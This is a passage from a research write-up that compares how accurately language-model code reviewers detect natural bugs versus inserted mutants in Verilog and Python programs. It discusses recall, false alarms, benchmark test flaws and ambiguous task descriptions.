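For each of 42 specifications, Mahmud had a correct module, a module with a natural bug and a mutant, so he could compare the two kinds of bug on the same tasks. Twelve models reviewed every module, which gave 504 verdicts on each kind of bug.

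| | Natural bugs | Mutants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buggy modules missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Recall | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| Correct modules rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The models missed natural bugs about three times as often as mutants. The correct modules were the same in both columns, and the reviewers never saw them next to a buggy version, so the small difference in false alarms is presumably variation between runs.

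Llama 3.3 70B made 9 of the 28 misses on natural bugs and 4 of the 9 on mutants. The other eleven models missed 4.1% of the natural bugs and 1.1% of the mutants, so the gap doesn't depend on one weak model. Ten of the twelve models missed fewer mutants than natural bugs. But all twelve judged the same 42 natural bugs, so a few unusually hard ones could account for much of the gap.

Mahmud suggests that a mutant is easier to spot because it changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model wrote to look right. One natural bug in the benchmark shows what he means. The specification asks for an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs match, and the module computes:

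```
~a ^ ~b
```

`^` means XOR, which outputs 1 when the inputs differ, and `~` flips a bit. Flipping both inputs doesn't change whether they differ, so the module still computes XOR, the opposite of what the specification asks for. A correct version would flip the result instead, with `~(a ^ b)`.

In the full set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses came from swapping the two branches of a conditional expression. The models missed these mutants 5.0% of the time, about the same rate as for natural bugs. This hints that swapped branches are harder to notice than other mutants, perhaps because the code still contains exactly the same names and symbols as the correct version, but ten misses are too few to be sure.

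### Failed tests that didn't reveal a bug

Mahmud started with 120 designs, but found that in six of them the "buggy" module had the same logic as the correct one. Three of these modules had an artificial delay that made their output arrive too late for the test. The other three differed from the correct version only at the very start of the simulation.

Reviewers who accepted these six modules were right, but the benchmark counted their verdicts as missed bugs. The modules accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses, and removing them lowered the share of bugs missed from 8.2% to 4.3%. The three modules with delays came from a single fine-tuned code generator. Because of them, most reviewers had appeared to miss 30–50% of that generator's bugs.

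Zhu and Ranawat found a similar problem when they tested repairs. GPT-5.5 was given the specification and tried to repair buggy modules. Of its 79 repairs, 64.6% passed when the simulator compared outputs from the first clock cycle onward, and 98.7% passed when the comparison skipped that cycle. A formal equivalence check also gave 98.7%.

This kind of error probably affects natural bugs more than mutants. A mutant keeps almost all of the correct module, including its startup behavior, while a model writing from scratch may handle startup differently. Mahmud removed the six faulty cases before comparing the two kinds of bug, so they don't explain the gap between 5.6% and 1.8%. In a benchmark without such an audit, similar cases could make natural bugs look harder than they are.

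### Bugs caught for the wrong reason

After the audit, 114 designs remained, 97 with natural bugs and 17 with bugs that engineers had inserted by hand. Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false-positive rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four bugs and rejected two correct modules. GPT-4.1 missed two bugs but rejected 67 correct modules.

A reviewer that rejects most code can reject buggy code without identifying the bug. Mahmud therefore had AI judges check the explanations for all 1,309 correct detections on these designs, and 94% named the real defect. A person checked the 50 explanations that the judges thought described a nonexistent defect, and agreed with the judges on 48.

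Weaker models did worse. Llama 3.3 70B labeled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but identified the real defect in only 41%. In another case, a module could reset at any time, although its specification allowed resets only on a clock tick. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both labeled the module as buggy, but they flagged a legal way of declaring an output and never mentioned the reset. By OpenAI's critique-bug inclusion measure, both would have missed this bug.

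The false alarms also depended on how Mahmud asked for a verdict. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the logic before giving its verdict, its false-positive rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but the share of bugs it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Asking for the same tracing after the verdict didn't help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) is consistent with this. Its prompts asked for the verdict first, and models rejected more correct Python programs when they also had to explain their verdicts and propose fixes.

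### When inserted bugs are easier, and when they are harder

Mahmud's mutants were easier for models to catch than natural bugs, while OpenAI's tampered bugs were harder for people to catch than ChatGPT's own bugs. How each group selected its bugs can explain these opposite results. Zhu and Ranawat kept a mutant if a simulation showed that its behaviour had changed, even if the change was obvious. OpenAI's selection favoured inserted bugs that were hard to catch and natural bugs that were easy to catch.

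A test on simple mutants can therefore overstate how well a reviewer catches natural bugs, and a test on bugs chosen to fool a critic can understate it. The size of the difference in one study can't be applied to the other, because Mahmud measured models and OpenAI measured people.

The gap can be much larger when the inserted and real bugs aren't in matched programs. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.847 on inserted bugs and 0.066 on bugs from real projects, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The typical code change was 5 lines long for the inserted bugs and 117 for the real ones. Every change longer than 50 lines came from a real project, and nearly all the shorter ones contained inserted bugs, so the study can't separate the effect of a bug's origin from the effect of length.

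### Python programs that pass the visible tests

The Python functions in Dong's study are solutions to exercises from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of programming problems that a project called EvalPlus had expanded with many more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions for each of 540 exercises. It was given the original tests but not the ones EvalPlus added.

| Test result | Solutions | Role in the study |
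| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed a visible test | 60 | Left out |
| Passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one | 110 | Buggy programs |
| Passed both sets | 910 | Correct programs, of which reviewers read 150 |

The visible tests had already caught the easier bugs. If Dong's standard reviewer had caught all 60 excluded programs, its recall would be 55% on all 170 faulty programs, compared with 30% on the 110 that remained. The harder bugs are still a sensible way to evaluate a reviewer, since a developer can find the easier ones by running the tests.

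If only blocking complaints count, more readings by the standard reviewer, GPT-5.6 Terra, found more bugs but also raised more false alarms:

| Method | Buggy programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| Eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| 20 readings by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| Eight readings, with an instruction to look for what the visible tests don't cover | 60.9% | 36.7% |

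(The 4.5% follows from Dong's figures for the gains between one reading and eight.) The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points of recall, so the reviewer hadn't reached its limit. Adding the instruction revealed more bugs than using three models did, at almost the same false-positive rate.

Most programs that pass the visible tests are correct, which lowers precision. If the reviewer read all 1,020 of them eight times each at these rates, it would flag 33 buggy programs and about 146 correct ones, so about 18% of the flagged programs would be buggy.

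Some of the "correct" programs could contain bugs that the hidden tests miss. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined 65 mutants that had passed EvalPlus's tests and found serious bugs in 49 of them. To look for such bugs, Dong tried to run 20 flagged programs on the inputs mentioned in the complaints. Two behaved differently from the reference solution, nine behaved the same, and the complaints about the other nine gave no usable input. This is little evidence that the false alarms identified real bugs.

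A reviewer can flag a buggy program without identifying its bug. Dong kept the full text of one reading, in which the reviewer flagged 9 of the 110 buggy programs. The reviewer described the actual failure in 5 to 7 of those 9, depending on how Dong combined the judgements of two AI raters.

### Bugs that depend on what the task left open

The three models never flagged 57 of the buggy programs. Dong's two AI raters judged that 44 of these depended on behaviour that the task description did not specify. They found only two cases in which the description specified the behaviour clearly but the visible tests did not cover it.

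*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives an example from MBPP in which the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. For the list `[2, 4.5, "a"]`, the answer could be 4.5, the largest number, or 2, the largest integer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote functions that return the largest number, but the tests require the largest integer.

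A reviewer that misreads the task the same way the writer did will see nothing wrong with the program. Richter and Papadakis found that models often settle on one wrong interpretation and repeat it every time. This could also limit how much repeated reviews help, if the reviewer repeats the writer's mistake each time.

Hardware tests have the same problem. In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found tasks whose tests require a register to start at a fixed value that the task description doesn't include. In *RTLReviewBench*, all twelve models rejected one supposedly correct module because it disagreed with a table in the specification. The models had read the table correctly, but the benchmark counted their rejections as false alarms.

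These cases make it less clear what a natural bug is. Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying to write correct code, and its program failed a test, but the program may still have followed the description. The failure shows only that the program differs from what the test's author intended. A good critic could still point out that the task is ambiguous, which would be more useful than calling the code wrong. Inserted bugs are less likely to raise this problem, because the person who plants one knows what they changed and can usually explain why the result is wrong.

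The figure of 44 out of 57 is uncertain. Both raters were AI models, and one was the agent that designed the study and wrote the rating instructions. In an earlier round of rating, the first question was whether the visible tests covered the failing input, and 46 of the 57 failures were attributed to gaps in those tests. Richter and Papadakis provide a partial outside check, because they independently named 12 MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Dong's buggy programs included solutions to 11 of them, and Dong's raters judged that the description left the answer open for nine of those 11.

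Unclear task descriptions also can't explain every miss. A third AI rater judged that the description left the answer open for 67% of the programs that no model had flagged, but also for 43% of those that at least one model had flagged. The rater gave conflicting judgments on 4 of the 11 programs it rated twice.

Dong then tried making the descriptions clearer. For 32 of the programs whose bugs the reviewer had missed, a model saw the failing inputs, but not the expected outputs, and added a rule to the description. Adding irrelevant text of the same length didn't help, but with the new rules the reviewer diagnosed nine of the bugs. The new rule contradicted the hidden tests in the other 23 cases, but in none of these nine. However, the nine bugs came from only five exercises, and the overall improvement wasn't statistically significant.

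Dong also inserted bugs into other programs, trying to choose bugs that clearly violated the task description. In eight readings, the standard reviewer flagged 90 of these 92 programs (98%), compared with 33 of the 110 natural bugs (30%). It flagged 12% of the programs before the bugs were inserted, so the higher rate wasn't simply due to it flagging more programs in general. A developer who tested the reviewer only on inserted bugs wouldn't have known that its recall on natural ones was so much lower.

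This comparison is much less controlled than Mahmud's. The two sets of bugs came from different exercises, and Dong later found that the procedure hadn't ensured the descriptions ruled out the inserted bugs. The natural bugs may have been harder to see, the tasks may have been less clear, or both.
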